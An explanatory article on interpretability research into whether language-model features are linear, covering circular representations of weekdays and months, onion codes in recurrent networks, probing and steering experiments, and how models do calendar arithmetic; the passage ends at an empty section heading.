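# Multidimensional Features in Language Models and the Linear Representation Hypothesis

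## The linear representation hypothesis and two meanings of "linear"

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how neural networks, particularly language models, encode information. A language model turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises it layer by layer. According to the hypothesis, this vector is the sum of smaller vectors, one for each property of the text that the model represents. Until 2024, most researchers used a form of the hypothesis in which every property also has a single direction of its own.

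*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., May 2024) reported a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. In several language models, the representations of the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and so do those of the months of the year. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction cannot represent it. Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on the meaning of "linear", which for some years had been used for two different claims.

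### Activations, features and the usual tools

An activation is the vector of numbers a model holds for a token at a given layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, it has 768 numbers. Researchers treat it as a point in "activation space", which has one axis per number. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in this space, such as the text being a question or the day being Tuesday.

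The idea that features are directions comes from older work on word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Many of the standard tools for studying activations build on this idea. A probe is a simple function, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of a learned vector and adds up the results, and a large total indicates that the property is present. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes along which a set of activations varies most, so researchers can plot activations with hundreds of dimensions in two. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person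 can recognise.

Researchers can only observe a model with these tools. To find out whether the model uses what they find, they intervene. Patching replaces part of an activation during a run, often with its value from another input, to test whether the output changes accordingly. Steering moves an activation along a chosen path to change the model's behaviour, most simply by adding a fixed vector.

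### The formula of 2022

The hypothesis got its best-known statement from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose that features 1, 2, 3 and so on have the values x₁, x₂, x₃ on some text. The activation is then

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is a fixed direction in activation space, the same for every text. Only the step from feature values to activation is linear. The values themselves can depend on the text in as complicated a way as you like.

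Elhage and colleagues thought networks would naturally represent features as directions, because most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature has a direction. A space of n dimensions has only n directions that are exactly perpendicular, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The small overlaps between features seldom cause confusion, since most features are absent from most texts. In one small experiment, a network with two dimensions and five features kept only the two most important when all the features were active most of the time. When each was inactive 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

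The formula joins two claims. One is that a feature contributes a single number times a single vector, which makes it one-dimensional. The other is that contributions add up, and that a stronger feature contributes a longer vector. It is possible to drop the first and keep the second, and Engels and colleagues wrote down what is left:

V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Here each f is a short list of numbers, and each V is a matrix that maps the list into that feature's own small subspace. For a circle, the list has two numbers and the subspace is a plane. The subspaces of different features are almost perpendicular. If every f has just one entry, this formula reduces to the 2022 one.

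### Seven days on a circle

In an idealised example of the difference, the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4 degrees (360/7) apart, with Monday at zero. The last column of the table gives the reading of a probe pointing in Tuesday's direction.

| Day | Angle | First axis | Second axis | Tuesday probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
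| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.90 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 | −0.22 |

On the first axis alone, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, 0.62. Wednesday ties with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Turning the axis by about 13 degrees towards Tuesday breaks the ties, but then Sunday falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Any single axis flattens the circle and puts days from opposite sides next to each other. With both axes, all seven days are distinct, and each is next to the days before and after it.

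Although the arithmetic allows each axis to be treated as a one-dimensional feature, Elhage and colleagues also asked that a feature's meaning not depend on the values of other features, and here it does. A value of 0.62 on the first axis means Tuesday if the value on the second is positive and Sunday if it is negative. Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature of this kind irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift will separate it into independent features or into features that never occur together.

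The Tuesday probe does work. It outputs 1.00 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 always identifies Tuesday. A researcher who trained only that probe would correctly conclude that Tuesday has a direction, but would have no evidence that the days lie on a circle.

### Addition and scaling

In July 2024 Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, revisited its definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes. He wrote that the definition had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and that his team had come to use "linear" for the second. He divided that second claim into two properties. The first is composition as addition, which means that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. The second is intensity as scaling, which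 means that a feature that is present more strongly has a longer vector in the same direction, with the same meaning.

The weekday circle can satisfy both conditions. Tuesday at intensity 2 is (1.25, 1.56). If the text is also a question, and questions are represented on a separate third axis, the activation might be (1.25, 1.56, 0.5), which still shows both that the day is Tuesday and that the text is a question.

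The two properties, scaling and addition, restrict the shapes a multidimensional feature can take. Olah describes scaling as making each point of a feature manifold (a curve or surface whose points stand for the values of one concept) trace out a ray as its intensity varies. As the intensity falls, the whole manifold contracts to zero, or to some fixed offset from zero. Because length represents intensity, any change of meaning has to be a change of angle. Olah notes that addition works if the manifold is perpendicular, or nearly so, to other features, though this is not strictly necessary and the exact condition is more complicated.

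He thought the question of dimension mattered much less than the question of addition and scaling. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability work can continue with small changes and may even get easier. If addition and scaling fail, many questions reopen, including how to think about a network's weights. A weight matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of its effects on each part, so a researcher can ask what a layer does to "Tuesday" without knowing what else is in the activation, but in general this works only if the activation is a sum of its features.

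Olah also thinks the older evidence from probing and steering experiments is still valuable. These experiments start from one meaning chosen in advance, and that meaning still corresponds to a ray when it is part of a manifold. He suggests thinking of the manifold as an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged.

Olah leaves open whether a manifold is anything more than a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. He grants that one could probably describe any multidimensional feature by a basis of one-dimensional ones, but proposes continuity as a reason to prefer the multidimensional description. For example, if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuum rather than seven separate points. He also asks whether a particular set of one-dimensional features might be an especially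 natural way to parameterise the manifold.

The idealised week gives another reason to treat the circle as a single feature. The sum of Tuesday's and Thursday's vectors is exactly Wednesday's vector at intensity 1.25, whereas separate features should be able to appear together without turning into a third. Addition can combine the circle with other features, but it can't represent two days on the circle at once.

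Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the interesting fact about the days of the week is that they are in calendar order, not that they resemble one another or share a subspace. The superposition hypothesis does not explain this order. The pentagon of 2022 supports his view. Its five features also form a ring, but they have no natural order, and the network spread them out only to keep them from interfering. So a ring of directions is weak evidence of a circular feature unless the order around it is meaningful.

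Engels and colleagues accepted this distinction in a footnote to a revised version of their paper, which kept the original title. They agreed that their circles are linear in the sense of lying within a low-dimensional linear subspace, and said they had meant "non-linear" only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. By ICLR 2025, they had also changed the title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The circles are evidence against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not against addition and scaling. They provide little evidence for addition and scaling either, because the SAEs used to find them are built on the assumption that activations are sums.

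### A code that does break linearity

In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues sketched a representation that is not linear in the mathematical sense. It combines two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into one number by storing a rounded-down x in the leading digit and y in the digits after it. If x is rounded down to one decimal place, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52 become 0.352. Both can be recovered, x only roughly, but not by a linear function. They doubted that networks would use such codes widely, because a network has to unpack them before it can compute with them and because training would have trouble finding them.

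Two years later, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a trained network that uses roughly this kind of code, which they reported in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They were testing the strong form of the hypothesis, that all or nearly all features are linear, as Smith (2024) had defined it in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak form, that many features are linear, already had good support.

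Their networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries everything forward in one state vector. The task was to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of every size learned the task, the smallest with 95 percent accuracy.

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own subspace. They tested this by patching. They ran the network on two sequences, copied the supposed subspace for certain positions from one state into the other, and checked whether exactly those tokens changed in the output. They then tried subspaces for pairs of adjacent tokens. Both guesses failed for the smallest networks. They noticed that the gates that admit new input in these networks closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, so each token entered the state with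 a smaller magnitude than the one before. This led them to guess that the network marks position by magnitude. The table shows how often an edit based on each guess produced the intended output, by the size of the state vector.

| Guess behind the edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each adjacent pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
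| A magnitude for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In simplified numbers, the network stores the sequence c, a, b as 1 × c + 0.1 × a + 0.01 × b. The first term is much larger than the others, so the network outputs c. It then receives c as its next input and removes it from the state, which leaves a as the largest term, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues call such encodings "onion representations".

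In Olah's terms, this representation lacks the scaling property. The state is still a sum of vectors, but 0.1 × a means that a is in second place, not that a is weakly present. Length therefore encodes position here, whereas in the weekday circle it encodes only intensity.

It is hard to judge how much this matters for language models. The magnitude edit also works well on the large networks, which have separate subspaces, so a high score in the bottom row is weak evidence for onions by itself. The small networks are thought to use onions because the linear edits also failed there, the gates showed the expected pattern, and ordinary probes could not decode the state all at once. The larger networks had enough space and stored the tokens linearly. The onion code also suits only tasks that use their items in sequence. Csordás and colleagues argue that language models are short of space too,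 given how many features they must hold, but they did not look for onions in transformers, which today's language models are built on.

### Storing a feature and reading it back

Olah considered adding to his definition a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise. This follows from the other properties when features are one-dimensional and well separated, but not when they lie on a manifold, because neighbouring points are nearly parallel. He was unsure how to formalise the condition or whether it belonged in the definition. He also suspected that models might bend a manifold through extra dimensions to keep neighbours further apart. If so, a clean circle on the first PCA axes shows only part of the structure, and some of what looks like leftover noise may help separate neighbouring points.

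Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, precisely distinguished the two meanings for one-dimensional features. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature values times fixed vectors, as in the 2022 formula. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature's value to within a small error. Linear accessibility is an additional requirement that involves a tradeoff, although the 2022 paper presented it as a benefit that comes with linear representation.

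Suppose a layer must store m features, of which at most k are active at once. If the decoder can be any algorithm, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, by classical results on recovering sparse signals. If the decoder has to be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions suffice and that no arrangement can do much better. That many suffice because a probe for one feature picks up a little of every other active feature, so to keep the total error below ε, each of the k overlaps must stay below ε/k. Random directions overlap that little once the number of dimensions reaches roughly (k/ε)² log m. Doubling the number of active features therefore about doubles the dimensions needed with an unrestricted decoder and about quadruples them with a linear one. For a fixed k, the number of features a layer can hold still grows exponentially with its number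 of dimensions in both cases, so superposition remains possible even with a linear decoder.

The proof also shows that a feature can have two directions, one for writing it and one for reading it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). These vectors are far from perpendicular, but the probe (1, −0.75) still reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy one. For probes to read features accurately, each must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' writing vectors. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the related argument that changing a model's coordinates changes steering vectors and probe vectors by different rules, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. They conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and they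 see no conflict between linearity and multidimensional features.

Treated as seven one-dimensional features, the days on the weekday circle are linearly represented but not linearly accessible with any precision. Monday's vector plus Wednesday's equals 1.25 times Tuesday's, so any linear probe in that plane that reads 1 on Tuesday must read at least 0.62 on Monday or on Wednesday. The threshold of 0.8 worked only because every day had the same intensity. At half strength, Tuesday reads 0.5 on the Tuesday probe, less than Monday does at full strength. Taking the largest reading from seven probes, one per day, finds the right day at any intensity, but taking the largest is not a linear operation. Linear probes can read the day's two coordinates in the plane exactly.

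## How circles for days and months were found

A ring of seven points can be described as one two-dimensional feature or as seven separate directions that happen to lie in the same plane. To choose between these descriptions, Engels and colleagues needed a test that does not depend on how a plot looks.

### When a feature is irreducible

They define a feature as a function that gives each input in some set a point with one or more coordinates. The feature is active only on those inputs. Some inputs are more common than others, so the points form a probability distribution p, and the test depends only on this distribution. Rotating and shifting the axes of a feature with two coordinates gives new coordinates a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes makes it separable or a mixture.

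Separable means that a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The example Engels and colleagues give is the latitude and longitude of a place name. Both are present whenever the text mentions a place, but if knowing one gives no information about the other, they are two features side by side. (The example is idealised. Real places cluster on land, so latitude does carry some information about longitude.)

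A mixture has two parts that never occur together, one of which lies on a line:

p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b)

Here w is the share of inputs that fall on the line, and δ(b), the Dirac delta, means that b is exactly zero for those inputs. An example is dog breed, stored with one axis per breed. A token that names a poodle does not name a beagle, so each breed can be split off as a separate one-dimensional feature.

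Real activations are noisy and satisfy neither condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each condition with a score. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b on average, and the minimum is over all rotations. A score of zero means that the feature is separable. In two dimensions, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles and estimate I at each by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid. The ε-mixture index is

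M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Each choice of v and c defines a line, and v·f + c is proportional to the distance of the point f from that line. The index M is the largest share of points that fall within a narrow band around a single line. The band extends on each side by ε times the root-mean-square distance of all the points from the line, with ε set to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

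### The definition applied to seven exact points

Weekdays are an awkward case for this definition because they are mutually exclusive, just as poodle and beagle are. Suppose a model placed the seven days, all equally common, exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon. The points would not be separable, because independent coordinates would put them on a rectangular grid. Since seven is prime, that grid would have to be a single row, and the corners of a heptagon don't lie on one line.

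Under a literal reading of the definition, however, the seven days are a mixture. A line through Monday and Tuesday, taken as the axis b = 0, contains 2/7 of the probability. The other five days lie off the line, and the two groups never occur together, so the formula holds with w = 2/7. The remaining days can be split in the same way. A continuous circle can't, because a line crosses it in at most two points, and those have probability zero.

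The definition is written for probability densities, which seven exact points do not have, but it can plausibly cover them because it already uses the Dirac delta to put probability on a line. The bigger problem is that a tiny amount of noise changes the ring from reducible to irreducible. If each day is a very small blob instead of a point, no line holds any probability.

The ε-mixture index removes this jump. With ε at 0.1, no band is wide enough to contain three corners of a heptagon, so the exact ring scores 2/7, or 0.29, and the slightly noisy ring scores about the same. A perfect continuous circle scores about 0.22. By this measure, a discrete ring is almost as irreducible as a continuous one, so a low score is not evidence of continuity. Engels and colleagues note that the days in their plots cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*,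 Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) also found seven clusters separated by empty arcs when they ran natural text through Llama-3.1-8B.

The weekday feature in GPT-2 scores 0.475 on the mixture index and 0.95 bits on the separability index. Seven exact points would score 0.29 and 1.95 bits, so the real feature looks more reducible on both. Weak activations near the centre of the ring probably explain part of the gap, since a single band there can contain points from several days. Neither index has a natural cut-off, and Engels and colleagues called one of their synthetic features a likely mixture at a score of only 0.36. They base their case for the weekday feature on its scoring better than typical groups of SAE directions in the same model.

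The researchers also considered a definition based on computation, under which a subspace is reducible if it can be split without changing the model's answers. That would be closer to what most people want to know, but it requires choosing a set of prompts in advance, and they wanted to search without first deciding what to look for.

### The search

The search starts from the argument that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent a circle more sparsely with many dictionary directions than with two. Training penalises the SAE for using more directions at once. It needs both directions to rebuild most points if it has only two for the plane, whereas it can rebuild each point from the few nearest directions if it has many spread around the circle. In a toy experiment with a single circle, the sparsity penalty fell from 1.93 with two directions to about 1.27 with ten. The ten directions spread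 out around the circle but had no natural positions on it.

A circle should therefore show up in the dictionary as a family of directions, each similar to its neighbours. Engels and colleagues look for such families in three steps.

1. They group the dictionary directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Days on opposite sides of the ring are not similar: in the idealised week, Monday and Thursday have a cosine similarity of −0.90. But neighbouring days have 0.62, so a chain of neighbours can join all seven. For Mistral 7B, the procedure links each direction to its two nearest, deletes links below 0.5, and treats each connected group as a cluster. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that divides a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups.
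2. They run the SAE on a large set of activations, set every dictionary entry outside one cluster to zero, and rebuild the activations from what is left. They skip any activation that uses none of the cluster's directions. The result is a cloud of points that shows what this cluster alone contributes.
3. They plot the cloud on its main PCA axes and look for a shape, or compute the two indices.

On synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the procedure recovered both almost exactly. Its weak point is the grouping step, which later researchers have criticised for relying on cosine similarity. Engels and colleagues suggested combining cosine similarity with a measure of how often two directions are active on the same tokens. They also varied the 0.5 threshold. The weekdays stayed together over a fairly wide range of values, though a very high threshold split them up and a very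 low one merged everything into one cluster.

### The circles

In layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2, Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 dictionary directions into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 by eye. In three of these clusters, the days of the week, the months of the year, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in the right order. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they found about 2,700 clusters among 65,536 directions, inspected about 2,000 of them, and saw rings for days and months. The Mistral rings also had a few extra points in sensible places, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

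The ring usually appears on the second and third PCA axes. The first axis is an "intensity" direction, and the ring's radius grows along it, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is best thought of as a cone. One would also expect a cone from Olah's scaling property.

To check whether ranking by the indices would turn up the same clusters, they scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by (1 − M) × S, averaging each index over several pairs of PCA axes. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. All three are in the top 3 percent, which is good evidence that the indices measure something relevant to these shapes. But the ranking depends on how the two indices are combined. Under another reasonable rule, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th. Several clusters with no obvious interpretation scored as well as the calendar ones, so a person still has to recognise the circles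 among the candidates the indices produce.

The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, a follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, compared SAEs of different sizes. The smallest, with 768 directions, had a single direction that was active on every day of the week. The largest, with 98,304, had seven that were each active on one day and three that were active on all of them. A ring can only appear in a dictionary large enough to separate the days. A different clustering method in the same post produced a group of directions for individual years but none for weekdays or months.

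### Superposition with subspaces

Engels and colleagues used these results to revise the superposition hypothesis. Their version starts from the sum V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … and adds that every feature in it is irreducible. It also replaces "almost perpendicular" with the precise condition that any two subspaces are δ-orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any unit vector from one with any unit vector from the other is at most δ in absolute value.

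Extra dimensions have a cost. Engels and colleagues prove that a space of d dimensions has room for at least

(1/k) · exp(C·d·δ²/k²)

such subspaces, where k is the largest number of dimensions a feature may have and C is a constant. The number still grows exponentially with d, but moving from lines to planes divides the exponent by four. If the true limit is close to this figure, a model should use a plane only for features that really need one. Their upper bound is far higher, though, so the actual cost is unknown.

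The searches support this hypothesis only weakly. After inspecting about 2,500 clusters, Engels and colleagues had found five clear circles, all from the calendar, and they wrote that it was unclear why they had not found more. The searches don't show whether the researchers failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, whether most multidimensional features have more than two dimensions, whether the clustering is too weak, or whether there are few such features.

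### Why the circles arise

Mendel pointed out that the superposition hypothesis does not explain why the days are in calendar order. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the order from simple word counts.

They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which assign each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words appear near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j appear close together. Training such a model approximately finds the main patterns in a table with one entry for each pair of words:

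Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is positive if the two words appear together more often than expected by chance, and negative if less often. The patterns are the eigenvectors of the table. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, and its eigenvalue λ determines how large the coordinates are.

The key assumption is that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February appear together about as often as November and December do. Each row of the months' part of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of every such table are waves. Numbering the months m from 0 to 11, and leaving out a common scale factor, the vector for month m is

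(√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …)

The first two coordinates go around a circle once a year. They come first because months farther apart appear together less often, which gives the slowest wave the largest eigenvalue. The sine and cosine have the same eigenvalue, so no axis within the plane is special. This fits the view of the circle as a single two-dimensional feature. The later coordinates are faster waves that bend the circle through extra dimensions, much as Olah suspected. Years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve for them.

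Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings they trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In the Wikipedia embeddings, "May", which is also a verb, was out of place. In Gemma, a prompt that made clear "May" was a month fixed the problem, and the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

Karkada and colleagues then removed the evidence that the explanation seems to rest on by setting the entry for every pair of months in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months appeared together exactly as often as chance. Vectors with as many dimensions as the 25,000-word vocabulary would reproduce those zeros, and the ring would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a ring in the correct order because the rest of the vocabulary supplied the information. "Ski" appears more often near "December"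 and "beach" more often near "August", and thousands of such words together produce a yearly wave that changing 144 entries barely affects. The ring also remained when they reduced the table to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, but it disappeared when they replaced the seasonal words with number words.

This is strong evidence about word embeddings. The proofs do not cover a network that adjusts its vectors to context, so for language models the evidence is only that the predicted and observed shapes match. The experiments used months, years and US states, not weekdays, so the explanation extends to the weekday circle by analogy, though the analogy is a natural one.

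*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the result from shifts along a calendar to other symmetries. If a group of transformations leaves the word counts unchanged, the embeddings are built from that group's irreducible representations, which are its smallest building blocks. ("Irreducible" is an algebraic term here and does not refer to the test of Engels and colleagues.) For the months, these building blocks are the waves that Karkada and colleagues had found. The predicted month vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

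Storan and colleagues also studied two cases with different shapes. In 371 chorales by Bach, the statistics of the 24 major and minor chords stay roughly the same under transposition and inversion. They predicted two interleaved rings, one of major and one of minor chords, and the chord embeddings matched the prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other objects in the sky, the symmetry is rotation of a sphere, and the corresponding waves are spherical harmonics, patterns of vibration on a sphere's surface. They found these patterns in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined. Embeddings from four astronomy books matched less closely, at 0.55, which they attribute to the small amount of text.

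Since word counts alone can produce a circle, finding one is not evidence that a model computes with it. A word embedding model has the same circle of months and does no calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 also has clear circles for days and months, but when Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it answered 8 of 49 correctly for days and 10 of 144 for months. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12. A model that can do such arithmetic may still use a circle that comes from word statistics, but only interventions on the circle can show whether it does.

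## Whether models use the circles, and whether the circles are continuous

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circles by asking them questions whose answers depend on the day or month, and then editing the circle.

### Moving a day around the circle

A typical prompt was "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". The prompts combined every day with every number from one to seven, for 49 prompts, and every month with every number from one to twelve, for 144. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Neither model could do the same arithmetic with plain numbers, in prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

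The edit takes place at the token that names the day. Engels and colleagues took the five main PCA axes of the activations there and trained a linear probe to place day number d, counting from Monday as 0, at the point (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)) on a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they built a new activation:

new activation = average over all prompts + shift in the probe's plane from the average to Thursday's point

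The formula uses only Thursday's ideal position on the circle, not anything from a real prompt about Thursday. It sets everything outside the plane to its average value, because models often store backup copies of information that could override the edit. If the model now completes "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday", the later layers got the starting day from the plane alone.

They scored each edit by taking the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. A negative difference means that the edit worked, and at −2 the new answer is about seven times as probable as the original.

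In the early layers, the edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It usually had more effect than copying all five PCA axes from a real prompt, but that comparison favours the circle, because when only those axes were copied, the rest of the activation still encoded the old day. The effect dropped at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

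A probe trained to find a circle might find one that matters only for these prompts. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Mistral with the plane from their SAE search, which had used general text. At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the original probe. The SAE plane also transferred better between layers. At layer 6, it gave a difference of −2.32, while the layer 8 probe gave 0.03, leaving the two answers about level. So the circle in general text seems to be the same as the one in the calendar questions.

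At layer 5 of Mistral, they also tested positions other than those of the seven days, using 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2. They concluded from the model's answers that the angle encodes the day, which fits Olah's idea that length represents only intensity.

These experiments are good evidence that the models use the plane to identify the day. They don't establish that the plane holds one circular feature, because writing in Thursday's point would be the same operation if the plane held seven separate directions. They also don't show how the models get from Thursday to Saturday. At layer 25 of Mistral, on the last token, Engels and colleagues subtracted everything that the named day and the number could explain separately, and the answers formed a clear circle in what was left. They suggested that the model might use something like the "clock" algorithm found in small networks trained on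 modular addition, which represents each number as an angle and adds the angles.

### Six plus August is fourteen

Llama-3.1-8B, at least, does the addition differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums.

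To find where the addition happens, they searched for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable results. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. On the last token, just before the neurons of layer 18, swapping worked for both the month and the number. In the three calendar tasks, these swaps gave the predicted answer at least 93 percent of the time. Just after those neurons, swapping the month mostly failed, but swapping the answer worked. Much of the addition therefore happens in layer 18.

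If the model rotated the calendar circle, the circle should be present at this point. Feucht and colleagues found it at the token naming the day or month, but they could not reliably find one for the answer on the last token until layers 22 to 25. By itself, this is weak evidence against rotation, because their probe covered only the five main PCA axes, and Engels and colleagues had already found that other information can keep PCA from revealing the answer's circle.

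The stronger evidence comes from swaps between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. This second swap worked for more than 60 percent of the month prompts, counting outputs exactly 100 too high, such as 114, as successes. It never made the model output a month.

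The model also output different numbers for sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21, which both correspond to September. A rotation around a circle of twelve months could not have distinguished these sums, because they are the same point on it. When the model gave the wrong month, as for "twenty months after October", the swap still revealed the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month.

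The sum is itself stored on circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The number 14 lies four tenths of the way around the circle of period 10, in the same place as 4 and 24, and four fifths of the way around the circle of period 5. Period 2 needs only one dimension because it has just two positions, odd and even. Moving an activation along these circles also changed the answers to calendar questions, although the movement had to be ten times the natural size and failed on some prompts.

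In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer's total, account for most of that layer's contribution to the addition. Each neuron's response to the sum repeats with one of these periods, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. The table gives the model's accuracy when Feucht and colleagues switched off these neurons, and when they instead switched off all the others in the layer.

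| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Adding two numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Accuracy without the 28 neurons is still well above chance, so the model must have other ways to reach some answers.

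The model's mistakes also fit ordinary addition better than rotation. On month questions with numbers up to 24, Llama-3.1-8B was always right when the sum stayed within December, but only 55 percent of the time when it ran into another year. If the model were rotating around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. Part of the gap arises because questions that cross into a new year tend to involve larger numbers. In the earlier experiment, Mistral got all seven questions about "seven days from" a day wrong, which is also odd for a rotation, since a full turn should return the day in the question.

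The case is weaker for weekdays than for months. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday sums into addition prompts, the outputs were consistently four too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, though they are confident that it uses the addition neurons. They studied only one model and only forward counting, so questions such as "four months before July" might work differently.

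### What the circle does in the calculation

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they intervene at different stages. Engels and colleagues edited the token that names the day, mostly in early layers, which changed the day the model started from. Feucht and colleagues examined the last token at layer 18, where the model adds. A model can store "August" as a point on the circle of months, convert that point to the number 8, and add 6 without rotating the point around the circle. Moving the point to September would still change the answer, because the model would then convert it to 9.

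Engels and colleagues described the circles as "the fundamental unit of computation" for these tasks. That description now looks too strong for Llama-3.1-8B, where the calendar circle carries an input to the calculation but the model does not compute the sum by rotating it. The circle may also help produce the final answer, since Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February, and a circle of answers appears a few layers later. Nobody has shown that Mistral and Llama 3 8B, the models on which Engels and colleagues ran their edits, use the same decimal mechanism.

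The claim that all features are one-dimensional still fails after this correction. The circles of period 5 and 10 need two dimensions, as the weekday circle does, and the evidence that the model computes with them is more direct.

### Between one day and the next

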